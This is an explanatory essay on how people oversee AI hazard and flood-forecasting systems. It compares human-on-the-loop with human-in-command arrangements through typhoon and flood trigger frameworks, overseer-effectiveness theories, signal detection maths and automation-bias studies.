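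River floods can allow more time. The Cameroon Red Cross's flood protocol, described in IFRC's *Summary of the Early Action Protocol* (2026), has an action window of four to nine days, long enough to check a new forecast before spending all the money. Such a check might be worthwhile. IFRC's review of its simplified protocols found that agencies had activated five by June 2025, and in two cases the hazard never came. But in two of the other three, the activation came much closer to the event than planned, and people missed out on help. Five cases are too few to estimate a false alarm rate, but they suggest that agencies should place any additional check after the work has started, where it can save money without delaying the first steps.

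Another option is to require human confirmation for some triggers and not for others. OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Framework Philippines* (2025) makes up to 6 million US dollars available for typhoons. A readiness trigger applies three to seven days before landfall, when forecasters expect winds above 177 km/h in certain regions. An activation trigger, based on the 510 model's damage estimates, applies up to 72 hours before landfall. Meeting either trigger activates the framework immediately. If the storm meets neither but later becomes a super typhoon, with winds of 185 km/h or more, the agencies must meet and agree before acting.

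OCHA also estimated how often storms would meet each trigger, and put the activation trigger at about once every 3.4 years. If every activation used the full 6 million dollars, the cost would average about 1.8 million dollars a year. Officials who find that too much can raise the threshold before the season starts. This gives them considerable control over spending, even though they will not review the damage forecast for each municipality.

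Nigeria has a similar framework for floods on the Benue River. It uses forecasts from the Global Flood Awareness System and Google's AI-based Flood Hub (Anticipation Hub, 2025). In September 2025, the awareness system forecast a flow of at least 3,132 cubic metres per second at Wuroboki within five days, according to the UN's World Food Programme (WFP). The government's hydrological and meteorological agencies confirmed the forecasts, and the framework released $7 million, according to a separate account by Anticipation Hub (2025). OCHA's *Nigeria* records that officials and aid workers then spent three days in November reviewing what had worked and what had failed.

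### Typhoon Fung-wong

The Philippine protocol was tested in November 2025, when Typhoon Fung-wong, known locally as Uwan, approached Luzon. PAGASA forecast winds of 185 km/h, which met the wind trigger. According to IFRC's *Early Action Protocol Activation Report* (2026), the Red Cross selected 224 households in three provinces. Crews reinforced 176 homes before the weather became too dangerous, and delivered another 13 kits of materials that they could not install. The report's 93% installation rate is based only on the 189 kits delivered, and the rate for all 224 selected households was 79%.

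The Red Cross requested the money on 6 November, but the transfer did not arrive until 11 November, two days after the typhoon struck. A weekend caused part of the delay. The work went ahead only because local branches used other funds and suppliers agreed to wait for payment. By contrast, the UN reports that its emergency fund acted within two minutes of confirming an activation for the same storm. A pre-agreed trigger gives officials little control over what happens if the money arrives after the storm.

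Afterwards, the Red Cross and its partners considered moving the trigger to four or five days before impact to give crews more time. They kept it at 72 hours because forecasts made that early were too uncertain. In effect, they accepted that crews would sometimes not finish in time, in exchange for fewer false alarms. A decision like this shapes the response to every later typhoon and can be made before a storm.

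People can also make exceptions to a rule they have set. In October 2022, under an earlier version of the protocol, Typhoon Paeng met the damage trigger with only 56 hours to go, but the rules required 72. According to the *Philippines Typhoon Paeng EAP Early Action Update*, local branches confirmed that they could still do the work in time, and the Red Cross obtained an exception. This exception seems sensible, but frequent ones would bring back the last-minute arguments that triggers are supposed to avoid.

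### Command in name only

Critics can object that many authorities described as "in command" have no real control. The argument runs as follows:

1. To be in command of a system, an authority must be able to recognise when to change or stop it, and must be able to do so.
2. An authority that never sees individual results cannot recognise when they are going wrong.
3. An authority with no working alternative cannot stop the model, because it would then have no forecasts at all.
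4. Many authorities never see individual results or have no working alternative.
5. These authorities therefore command in name only.

Regulators have noticed a similar gap between the formal and actual powers of people who operate AI systems. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists several wrong assumptions about oversight, including that operators have the authority to decide and suitable means of overriding the system. A council can be in the same position if its contract lets it switch off the model but its staff no longer know how to forecast a flood without it.

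However, the claim about individual results is too strong. The Philippine Red Cross decides which storms release money by setting the numbers in the triggers. If it raised the threshold from 50,000 houses to 100,000, some storms would no longer qualify. To set those numbers well, it needs a record of how the triggers perform, including when they don't activate. IFRC notes that the Philippine Red Cross reviewed both activations and non-activations in February 2025. Similarly, if Ostrey's council knows that its model warned of 12 of the last 15 floods, it knows that the model missed one in five, even if the council has never opened an alert.

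Such a record is much less useful for rare disasters. Ten years of data have only about an 18% chance of including a once-in-50-years flood, so Ostrey's council may have no evidence about the floods it most needs to predict. It would have to rely on tests and outside reviews. OCHA had such a review for the typhoon model, and 510's *Model Report* (2022) summarises the outside experts' findings.

Knowing a model's general weaknesses can also be enough to set better limits, without anyone having to spot an error in a particular forecast. *Impact-based forecasting for anticipatory action to typhoons in the Philippines*, from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, warns that the damage model cannot be better than the weather forecasts it receives. Three days ahead, the model cannot capture typhoons that later intensify rapidly. The Red Cross included the wind trigger partly for this reason,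 and OCHA also allowed for the problem by adding its later trigger for super typhoons.

The claim about alternatives is harder to answer. If Ostrey has dismissed its hydrologists and let its upstream gauge rust, the council must renew the contract at each annual vote. The supplier can raise the price or change the threshold, knowing that the town cannot leave. Dependence can also arise without a profit motive. 510 publishes the code of its typhoon model under an open licence, but anyone who wants to run the operational version needs data and login details from 510.

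The Philippine Red Cross is less dependent on the 510 model than this suggests, because its wind trigger works without it. Fung-wong showed that the organisation can act on that trigger alone. However, a wind forecast does not estimate how many houses each town will lose. PAGASA's forecasters may also rely on some of the same weather models, in which case both methods could be wrong about the same storm. Even so, a fallback can be less useful than the model on a normal day, as long as it is better when people need to switch the model off.

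### What real command would need

For Ostrey, the fallback could be the rule its hydrologists used before they had AI: if the river passes 2.5 metres at the upstream gauge, it will reach the quay about nine hours later. The council would have to maintain the gauge and pay for a method it hopes never to need. It could test the arrangement by switching off the model for a day each autumn and having staff produce the forecast themselves.

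Being able to stop using a model requires staff who can still do the work without it. The EESC warned in a 2017 opinion that workers could lose key skills by using AI, and a town with one experienced hydrologist could lose its fallback when that person retires. Staff also need to understand the model well enough to question the supplier. According to the Anticipation Hub, 510 is handing over its trigger model to the Philippine Red Cross's operations centre, which should reduce dependence on the Netherlands if the centre also gets the data and the people to run it.

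The contract matters because limits set in advance do little if the supplier can change them. Ostrey's council would need notice of every update and the right to keep the old version until its staff had tested the new one. With those rights, it could have refused the change from 60% to 80%. It would also need copies of all past forecasts, including those that raised no alert, so that it could count the misses, and the right to take its data with it when it left the supplier.

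Finally, approval for the whole system can expire on a review date, so that it stays in use only if people decide to keep it. OCHA's typhoon framework is valid for two years and the Red Cross protocol for five. An expiry date is safe only if there is a fallback, because otherwise a town could lose its flood warnings when the council postpones the renewal decision. A short term also leaves little experience to review. If storms meet OCHA's activation trigger once every 3.4 years on average, there is about an even chance that two years will pass without one, and officials will then have to judge the model by the storms for which it released no money.

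## How the two arrangements differ and fit together

In Ostrey, the duty hydrologist can cancel tonight's evacuation message, and the council can stop using the flood model altogether. Neither can do the other's job, because the hydrologist has no authority to change the 60% threshold for sending messages and the council won't meet before the river reaches the quay.

| | Human-on-the-loop | Human-in-command |
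|---|---|---|
| What people control | A particular result, such as one message | The use of the system and its limits |
| Default | The result takes effect | The system stays in use under its current limits |
| Time scale | Usually seconds to hours, or weeks for a work order | Usually months or years, or a day for an emergency suspension |
| Who holds the power | A duty officer, operator or engineer | A council, ministry or group of managers |
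| What they must know | Whether this result is wrong and how to stop it in time | How often the system fails, under what conditions, and what could replace it |
| Typical failure | The overseer misses an error or reacts too late | The limits go out of date, or nobody can manage without the system |

Under human-in-command, a review date reverses the default, so use of the model ends on that date unless the council renews it. The council is then in the loop for the decision to keep using the model, while the hydrologist remains on the loop for each message, which goes out unless the hydrologist stops it.

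### Gates, switches and thresholds

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a person in the loop to a gate and a person on the loop to a switch. Nothing gets through the gate until someone opens it, whereas the switch diverts something that is already moving. A hydrologist who signs every message without reading it is still a gate, because no message can go out unsigned, but provides no oversight.

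Baum and Laux divide human-on-the-loop oversight by timing and do not use the term human-in-command. A person can intervene while the system runs, review its results later and correct its future behaviour, or set limits in advance and revise them based on experience. This last kind covers most of what Ostrey's council does. Baum and Laux count a limit that nobody can revise as part of the system's design, not as oversight.

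Under this classification, much of human-in-command is a kind of human-on-the-loop, whereas the European Commission treats the two as separate. Separate names are safer, because a yearly review of the threshold cannot stop an individual message from going out.

A formal account from computer science separates the power to stop a result from the power to change it. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, start from the oracle machine, a theoretical computer that can pause and put a question to an outside source. In their version, the outside source is a person. A question counts as real only if different answers can lead to different outputs, and the option of stopping the machine with no output does not count. This gives three kinds of involvement:

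- In trivial monitoring, the machine asks no real questions, and the person can only stop it.
- In endpoint action, the machine asks one real question at the end, and the answer is the output.
- In involved interaction, the machine asks more than one real question, with no limit fixed in advance.

Ostrey's model produces a flood warning from weather and river data. If the hydrologist has only a cancel button, the town receives either the model's message or nothing. When the model correctly predicts a flood but names the wrong street, the hydrologist has to choose between a wrong warning and none at all. A hydrologist who can also choose which streets to warn can correct the mistake.

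"Trivial" is a mathematical term here, and Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that the power to stop a machine can be crucial for safety. They mention human-in-command but do not formalise it. One could formalise it by letting the council replace the function *m* with another, for example by raising the threshold to 70%. That would change the messages for every future *x*, including floods nobody has anticipated.

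### Four conditions for an effective overseer

An overseer with a cancel button can still be ineffective. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. Causal power means being able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including which action would help. Self-control means being able to decide on an action and carry it out. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests. All four are matters of degree, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting.

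Human-on-the-loop oversight is meant to give a person causal power over individual results, but it does so only if the button works and the intervention window is long enough. Sterz and colleagues call a control that makes no real difference a pseudo-option, and a cancel button for a ShakeAlert phone alert would be one for anyone who needed 20 seconds to use it. The arrangement does not guarantee the other three conditions. The hydrologist may not know that a branch has jammed the gauge, or may be asleep. If every cancellation requires a written report, the hydrologist may prefer to let a doubtful message go out.

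Several conditions can fail at once. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian. The safety driver could brake or steer at any moment, but was looking down after 19 minutes with nothing to do. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the car first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but didn't warn the driver until 0.2 seconds before it. That was too late for anyone to react. A more attentive driver might have seen the pedestrian without the warning, but the job made it hard to stay attentive.

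Human-in-command gives the council causal power over the model's use if the town has a fallback, but no power over tonight's message. Self-control is easier in one respect, since councillors can deliberate during the day and take advice, but a council can vote to review the model and then postpone the review until after the election. Sterz and colleagues wrote their conditions for individuals, and they note that their related definition of responsibility would need adapting for groups. For a council, the practical test might be whether it has ever changed a limit after bad results.

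The council has time to study the model's record but is not guaranteed to receive one. It may also have conflicting intentions. For example, a council that dismissed two hydrologists to pay for the model has a reason not to look closely at the model's misses.

### Reasons and responsibility

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) ask whether people control the system as a whole, including its designers, users and rules, rather than starting from a single overseer. They developed the account for autonomous weapons but intended it for other systems too. They call its two necessary conditions tracking and tracing.

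Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people responsible and to the relevant facts. The test is whether its behaviour would change if those reasons or facts changed. One image classifier told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but it did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. A flood model could have the same fault. If every flood in Ostrey's records came in winter, the model might learn to rely partly on the date, and a cloudburst in July would barely raise its forecast.

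The system also has to respond to what people value. Ostrey's council chose 60% because it considers a missed flood much worse than an unnecessary evacuation. If the clinic and most of the residents moved uphill, that reason would weaken and the threshold should rise. But it would rise only if someone reconsidered it, so human-in-command supports tracking only where people revise the limits.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) use a distinction between reasons close to an action and more distant ones. A self-driving car can brake and merge perfectly and still fail a passenger who wanted to get home safely rather than quickly. In Ostrey, the hydrologist can respond to close reasons, such as a jammed gauge or a school trip on the quay, while the council deals with distant ones, such as how many needless evacuations the town will accept to prevent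 one drowning. Oversight by only the hydrologist or only the council will neglect some of the reasons that matter.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that reasons weighed against each other may fail to favour a single option. One councillor may prefer a 40% threshold and another 60%, without either being mistaken. The model cannot be set to follow a preference that nobody has settled, so the council must choose the threshold rather than leave it at the supplier's default setting.

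Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who can understand both what it does and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. In Ostrey, the supplier's engineers might know that the model is poor at summer storms and assume that the town allows for this, while the mayor might accept full responsibility but believe that the model works all year. The town would then fail the tracing condition even with a hydrologist on the loop and a council in command.

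Naming someone on the rota does not solve this. Kozlovski points out that tracing in the Uber case would have required giving the safety driver suitable training and a system that made it possible to act, as well as designating the driver as responsible. Responsibility can instead be traced to an earlier decision, such as a driver's choice to get drunk before an accident. If a manager sets a ten-minute window knowing that the only hydrologist will be asleep, the manager is responsible for the wrong message sent at 3 a.m., even though nobody could have stopped it by then.

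The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same system. Under the account by Sterz and colleagues, a seismologist watching ShakeAlert could not effectively oversee phone alerts because they would lack causal power over them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that control does not require a human decision close in time to the outcome, so engineers who understood the thresholds and answered for them could satisfy their tracing condition. Their account is more useful for hazards that allow only seconds to respond because it focuses on people who can still make a difference. It is less useful for judging the night shift in Ostrey, where somebody has time to stop a mistake.

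Neither account guarantees good decisions. If the council set the threshold at 95% to protect hotel bookings, the model's output could faithfully reflect that reason, and it would be clear who was responsible.

### Two schemes for choosing an arrangement

Researchers disagree about when to use each arrangement, partly because they mean different things by "human-in-command". Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, choose the arrangement by risk. They rate the model's influence on a decision and the consequences of a wrong decision as low, medium or high, and combine the two ratings in a matrix. They assign human-on-the-loop oversight to low to medium risks, human-in-the-loop to medium to medium-high risks, and human-in-command to the highest risks.

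In this scheme, human-in-command mainly means that a person has the final say on each decision, which hardly differs from human-in-the-loop. For example, the scheme describes credit approvals as typically requiring human-in-the-loop review, but a worked example assigns bank loans to human-in-command. The loan officer in that example can also pause the AI if it proves biased, which is closer to command in the sense of authority over the AI's use.

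*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) chooses the form of oversight mainly by the type of task. It allows full automation where people are too slow, as in balancing a power grid's load within milliseconds. Human-on-the-loop oversight suits predictive maintenance and steady operation, and human-in-the-loop suits decisions with serious consequences, such as how to restore service after a failure. Under human-in-command, which is for crises, people define the goals, safety limits and conditions for escalation. The modes can operate side by side, and a system may switch between them.

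### A flood and a dam

Neither paper works through an example of issuing a flood warning or operating a dam, so the cases here are invented. The flood case is Ostrey's automatic evacuation message. The dam is an earth embankment 30 kilometres upstream, where one AI model schedules repairs to the spillway gate motors and another calculates when to open the gates.

| Decision | Kandikatla and Radeljić's risk matrix | Sharma and Pursiainen's task scheme |
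|---|---|---|
| Evacuation message in an ordinary flood | In command: a person has the final say | In the loop: a person approves the message |
| Evacuation message in an unprecedented flood | In command: a person has the final say | In command: people set goals and limits |
| Repairs to the gate motors | On the loop as maintenance, in command by the matrix | On the loop as maintenance, in the loop if safety is at stake |
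| Opening the spillway gates | In command: a person has the final say | In the loop, or automated if people are too slow |

Both schemes recommend human-in-command for the unprecedented flood, but they define it differently. The matrix requires the hydrologist to decide on each message, while the task scheme would let the model send messages by itself within limits that people have set. A town that copied the label without the definition would not know whether a message could go out without the hydrologist's decision.

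The risk of a task depends on more than its type, as the gate motors show. Kandikatla and Radeljić give predictive maintenance in manufacturing as an example of human-on-the-loop oversight, and Sharma and Pursiainen do the same for infrastructure. A failed factory motor stops production, but if a spillway motor seizes in a storm, the reservoir may rise over the dam. If work orders for the spillway motor went out automatically, the model's influence and the consequences of an error would both be high, so the strictest oversight in the matrix would apply. The matrix is more helpful here than the predictive maintenance example because the dam owner has to consider what the motor is for when using it.

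Whether an operator can approve each gate opening depends on the time available, which the matrix leaves out. Suppose the water is 1.5 metres below the top of the dam. In an ordinary storm it rises 10 centimetres an hour, leaving 15 hours for approvals. In a cloudburst it rises a metre an hour, leaving 90 minutes. If the access road has flooded and the operator needs two hours to reach the controls, the operator can approve an opening only half an hour after water starts pouring over the dam.

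Opening the gates by mistake could flood Ostrey's low streets, but water flowing over an earth dam can destroy it. The owner would therefore do better to let the gates open by default once the water is dangerously high and give the operator a way to stop them remotely. Kandikatla and Radeljić acknowledge that human review can cause harmful delays in emergencies. They propose matching oversight to risk, but this gives some of the most urgent decisions the slowest form of oversight. For example, they suggest human confirmation for collision avoidance in self-driving cars, where the Uber driver had a fifth of a second to react.

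The fire at Notre-Dame in 2019 shows how approval can fail. The alarm system was not AI, but a person had to confirm a fire before anyone called the fire brigade. Chiodo and colleagues recount that the employee on duty was on the third day of the job, and that the guard sent to check went to the attic of the wrong building. More than 30 minutes passed between the first alarm and the call. The rule existed to prevent false callouts, which do much less damage than a cathedral fire.

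Sharma and Pursiainen's scheme suits the dam better because response time is one of its criteria. But someone has to recognise a crisis before switching to the crisis arrangement, and the start of an unprecedented flood may look like the routine ones Ostrey sees twice a year. Sharma and Pursiainen also acknowledge that stress and information overload impair human judgement in a crisis, which makes a crisis a bad time to start setting limits.

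The matrix from Kandikatla and Radeljić assigns a single arrangement to each level of risk. Sharma and Pursiainen allow several to operate at once, but keep human-in-command mainly for crises and strategic decisions. It is better to decide how a person oversees each kind of result separately from who commands the system. Whether a person approves a result or monitors it should depend on the time available and the harm done by each default. Somebody should be in command of every system, including fully automated ones.

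### Oversight in layers

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework in which the arrangements can work together. At its centre is the task layer, made up of the AI system, its users, and the organisation and rules around them. The oversight layer surrounding it has at least three parts. Real-time oversight deals with individual results. Systemic oversight covers patterns across many results and can lead to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts.

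In Ostrey, the hydrologist provides real-time oversight, the town engineer provides systemic oversight by reviewing each season's messages, and a national inspector checks compliance. Human-in-command has no layer of its own. In the framework's hospital example, a committee restricts an AI tool to certain patient groups and a clinical lead suspends it for others. Both exercise command based on findings from the oversight layers.

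The layers depend on information passing between them. Suppose the hydrologist cancels three false messages in a month, all caused by the same gauge. If the engineer hears only that no false message reached the public, the month looks like a success and nobody repairs the gauge. Assigning several overseers can also weaken oversight if each relies on the others, a risk Gaube and colleagues found when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers.

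People in command can decide in advance when the real-time arrangement should change. Baum and colleagues call such rules escalation conditions in their work on AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and the idea is easy to apply to a flood model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends monitoring as the general rule, with individual approval for cases that exceed a certain value or involve vulnerable people. Ostrey's council could let messages to ordinary households go out by default but require a doctor's approval before moving patients from the clinic, since the journey could harm them.

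Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways in which rules made in advance can fail, which are failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. Ostrey's council might forget to include the riverside campsite, which would be a failure of specification. The supplier might enter the threshold for the wrong gauge, a failure of translation. A software update might make the model ignore the threshold, a failure of compliance. If nobody read the logs afterwards, inspection would fail and the earlier mistakes would remain. The hydrologist can catch some of the effects of these mistakes on the night, but only those that produce a message.

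### How much testing replaces an overseer

The European Commission's 2019 principle calls for more testing and stricter governance when there is less oversight, but it does not specify how much more. Suppose Ostrey's model schedules eight false evacuation messages in ten years and the hydrologist cancels six, so the town receives two. To remove the hydrologist without sending the town more false messages, the council would need a model that produced no more than two in ten years.

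The town's ten years of records are not enough to show this. If false messages occur independently at an average rate of 0.2 a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−0.2*T*), which is about 14% for ten years and 5% for fifteen. A model that was only just good enough would therefore have a one-in-seven chance of producing no false messages over the town's ten years. To rule out a worse model with 95% confidence, the council would need fifteen years without a false message. It could run the model on older weather records to cover the extra years, if the river and its gauges had not changed too much.

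The principle can also lead a council to test too little, because it may believe its oversight is stronger than it is. If the hydrologist cancels only one false message in eight, the town still receives the other seven, and the council needs to test nearly as much as it would with nobody on watch. The council should therefore count how many false messages its overseers stop and how many genuine warnings they cancel by mistake.

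Testing on past records cannot cover a flood larger than any in them. If the system forecasts such a flood, requiring approval could hold back the most important warning the town ever sends. The council could instead let the warning go out by default and have the system page the hydrologist, the engineer and the mayor as soon as the forecast exceeds the highest level on record.

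## Whether an overseer can notice a wrong result

Even with a working cancel button and plenty of time to press it, Ostrey's hydrologist can let a wrong evacuation message through because it looks right, or cancel a correct one because it looks wrong. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses both mistakes with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from background noise. Here the signal is an error by the AI system.

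### Sensitivity and threshold

Sensitivity is how well an overseer can tell wrong results from right ones. The response threshold is how much evidence of an error the overseer needs before acting. A hydrologist who can see the weather radar and a second gauge has higher sensitivity than one who sees only the model's forecast. If the mayor reprimands the hydrologist for cancelling a message, the threshold will probably rise, even though the hydrologist can still spot errors as well as before.

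An overseer who starts to catch more errors may have become better at seeing them or just more suspicious. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI models that check the work of other AI systems, points out that a single accuracy score cannot distinguish the two.

Signal detection theory measures sensitivity separately, using both the errors caught and the right results wrongly flagged:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

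The overseer's ability to tell wrong results from right ones is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of wrong results the overseer catches, F is the share of right results the overseer flags, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. An overseer who flags the same share of right results as wrong ones has a d′ of zero, even if they catch many errors.

### Why most overrides can be mistakes

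Ostrey's model makes a forecast every six hours, or 1,000 in about eight months. Suppose 20 of these are wrong, and the hydrologist catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the correct forecasts. The hydrologist's d′ is then about 2.2.

| | Wrong forecasts | Right forecasts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrologist overrides | 14 | 49 | 63 |
| Forecast stands | 6 | 931 | 937 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

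Only 14 of the 63 overrides, or 22%, are warranted, even though the hydrologist leaves 95% of the correct forecasts alone. There are 49 correct forecasts for every wrong one, so wrongly flagging a small share of the correct ones produces more overrides than catching a large share of the wrong ones.

The hydrologist has corrected 14 errors and introduced 49. The town gains only if an uncorrected error does more than 3.5 times (49/14) as much harm as an unwarranted override. Whether it does depends on whether the hydrologist is adding or cancelling a warning. An unnecessary flood warning wastes the town's evening, but cancelling a genuine one could kill people. The council might therefore ask for much stronger evidence for cancelling a warning than for adding one.

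If the supplier then improves the model until only 2 forecasts in 1,000 are wrong, the hydrologist, with the same sensitivity and threshold, catches 1.4 errors on average and wrongly overrides about 50 correct forecasts. Fewer than 3% of the overrides are now warranted, and the hydrologist's work is worthwhile only if an uncorrected error does at least about 36 times as much harm as an unwarranted override.

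The sensible response is to demand more evidence. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out how to calculate the best threshold from the sensitivity, the frequency of the signal, and the costs and benefits. In a simple version, the overseer should act when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong forecast as from a right one:

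β = (right forecasts ÷ wrong forecasts) × (harm of an unwarranted override ÷ harm of an uncorrected error)

If an uncorrected error does 15 times as much harm, β is about 3.3 when 20 forecasts are wrong, close to the threshold that the hydrologist already uses. When only 2 are wrong, β rises to about 33. The hydrologist would then flag only three or four correct forecasts but catch just 30% of the errors, assuming, as the theory usually does, two bell curves of equal width. The town is still better off, because 1.4 errors get through instead of 6. But a fully attentive overseer of a very good model should let most of the model's few errors pass, unless something raises the overseer's sensitivity.

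This makes it hard to judge overseers by how often they agree with a model. The European Data Protection Supervisor's paper on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), reports that an external audit found Spanish police followed VioGén, an algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Ostrey's hydrologist agrees with the model 94% of the time. Someone who approved everything without reading it would agree 100% of the time, but 95% agreement could come from a careful officer or from one who disagreed at random.

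### Experiments with planted errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated result, or to overlook something the system missed, despite contrary evidence. Many recent experiments on it come from medicine, where researchers can plant errors in cases with known answers.

In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could use conventional diagnostic resources and choose whether to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half were given the unmodified advice, and the other half were given advice with deliberate errors in three cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9% for the physicians given unmodified advice and 73.3% for those given advice with errors.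 After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

The loss was much larger in a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

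| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. After a year of good forecasts, a town is in a similar position to the radiologists after their first ten mammograms.

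Other experiments found automation bias much less often. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found it in about 7% of cases in a pathology experiment, where AI improved performance overall. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public, and found rates of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. These rates are lower partly because the experiment counted only people who had made their own identification, saw the AI contradict it, and switched to the AI's wrong answer. Forming an opinion first may also have protected participants from the bias.

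None of these figures can serve as an estimate for a flood-forecasting office. Planted errors made up 30% of the later mammograms and half the cases in Pakistan, a far higher rate than an agency would accept in a system it kept using. The experiments also mostly tested whether people follow wrong advice. Researchers studying automation in the 1990s distinguished this from failing to act because the system raised no alert. The West Point study measured only the first mistake, and the two medical experiments gave advice on every case. Failing to act is the more important mistake for floods that Ostrey's model misses.

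The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI system's suggestions while labelling data. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and those with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer.

### Attention and skill over time

If Ostrey's model makes 2 errors in 1,000 forecasts, the hydrologist receives a wrong forecast about once every four months. EDPS warns that attention declines when failures are this rare, and Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. This decline in attention can look like a sensible rise in the threshold, because the hydrologist catches fewer errors in both cases. But inattention reduces the hydrologist's sensitivity without any benefit in return.

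The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. The operator also gets less practice at the job once the system is doing it.

Recent evidence on loss of skill is mixed. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked first without AI, then with a system that detects polyps, then without it again. Inexperienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 31.9% of examinations before they had the system, 39.5% while they used it and 36.3% after they lost it. For experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. After adjustment for differences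 between patients, neither group's rate differed significantly between the two periods without AI.

An earlier study found that doctors lost skill after they began using similar software, and the Norwegian trial does not rule out a modest loss. Within the trial's margin of error, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp could have fallen by about a quarter. They also used the system for months, whereas a hydrologist might rely on a flood model for ten years. A loss of skill is more likely in Ostrey than in the Norwegian clinics because a flood model can replace the whole task of forecasting, while a doctor using a polyp detector still holds the instrument and watches the screen, and so keeps practising.

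### Why errors in hazard models are hard to see

According to Gaube and colleagues, an overseer can monitor successfully only if they have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. Hazard models make all three difficult, even for an attentive expert.

Forecasts of extreme events are the hardest to interpret. If the highest flood in Ostrey's records reached 4.2 metres and the model forecasts 6 metres, the hydrologist has to decide whether the model has failed or the town is about to have its worst flood on record. The forecast looks implausible in either case. An overseer who rejects implausible results will do well in ordinary years but may cancel a correct warning of a record flood, when a warning matters most.

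Many places have no measurements to compare a forecast with. Ostrey's hydrologist can check the river gauge the next morning, but a village on an ungauged tributary has only its residents' memories. Google trained the model behind its flash flood map on news reports, and a flood in a valley without a gauge or a reporter might never appear in the records. If the model missed such an unrecorded flood, the miss would count as a correct forecast of no flood.

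The events that would show whether a map or ranked list was right may take decades to happen. A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 26% chance of flooding at least once in 30 years. If the map is wrong and the true chance is 2% a year, the 30-year chance is 45%. Whether one house floods in that time is therefore weak evidence of whether the map is right. With a ranked list, engineers who rebuild the drain at the top never find out whether it would have failed.

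The overseer's other sources can also share the model's mistakes. Ostrey's old rule of thumb uses the same upstream gauge as the model. If that gauge jams, the rule and the model will agree, and checking one against the other will make the hydrologist more confident in a wrong forecast. If half of the model's 20 errors come from that gauge, this check can reveal at most the other ten, however skilled the hydrologist is. Phoning someone on the quay, who can see the water level directly, might be a better check than a second screen.

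### Green's argument against relying on overseers

Some critics conclude that governments should stop treating human oversight as a safeguard. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human involvement. Green uses "human oversight" for a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result, which covers human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight but not human-in-command. The argument has six steps:

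1. These policies let governments use algorithms in important decisions on condition that a person oversees the results.
2. This protects the public only if people can recognise wrong results and correct them without spoiling right ones.
3. Most of the evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
4. The policies therefore fail to give the protection they promise.
5. The promise nevertheless reassures officials, courts and the public, and moves the blame for errors from the leaders and suppliers who chose the tool to front-line staff.
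6. The policies therefore lend legitimacy to flawed tools.

Green argues that people oversee algorithms badly, citing police in London who judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In several US jurisdictions, judges often overrode an algorithm's advice to release defendants, and detained more people than it recommended. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

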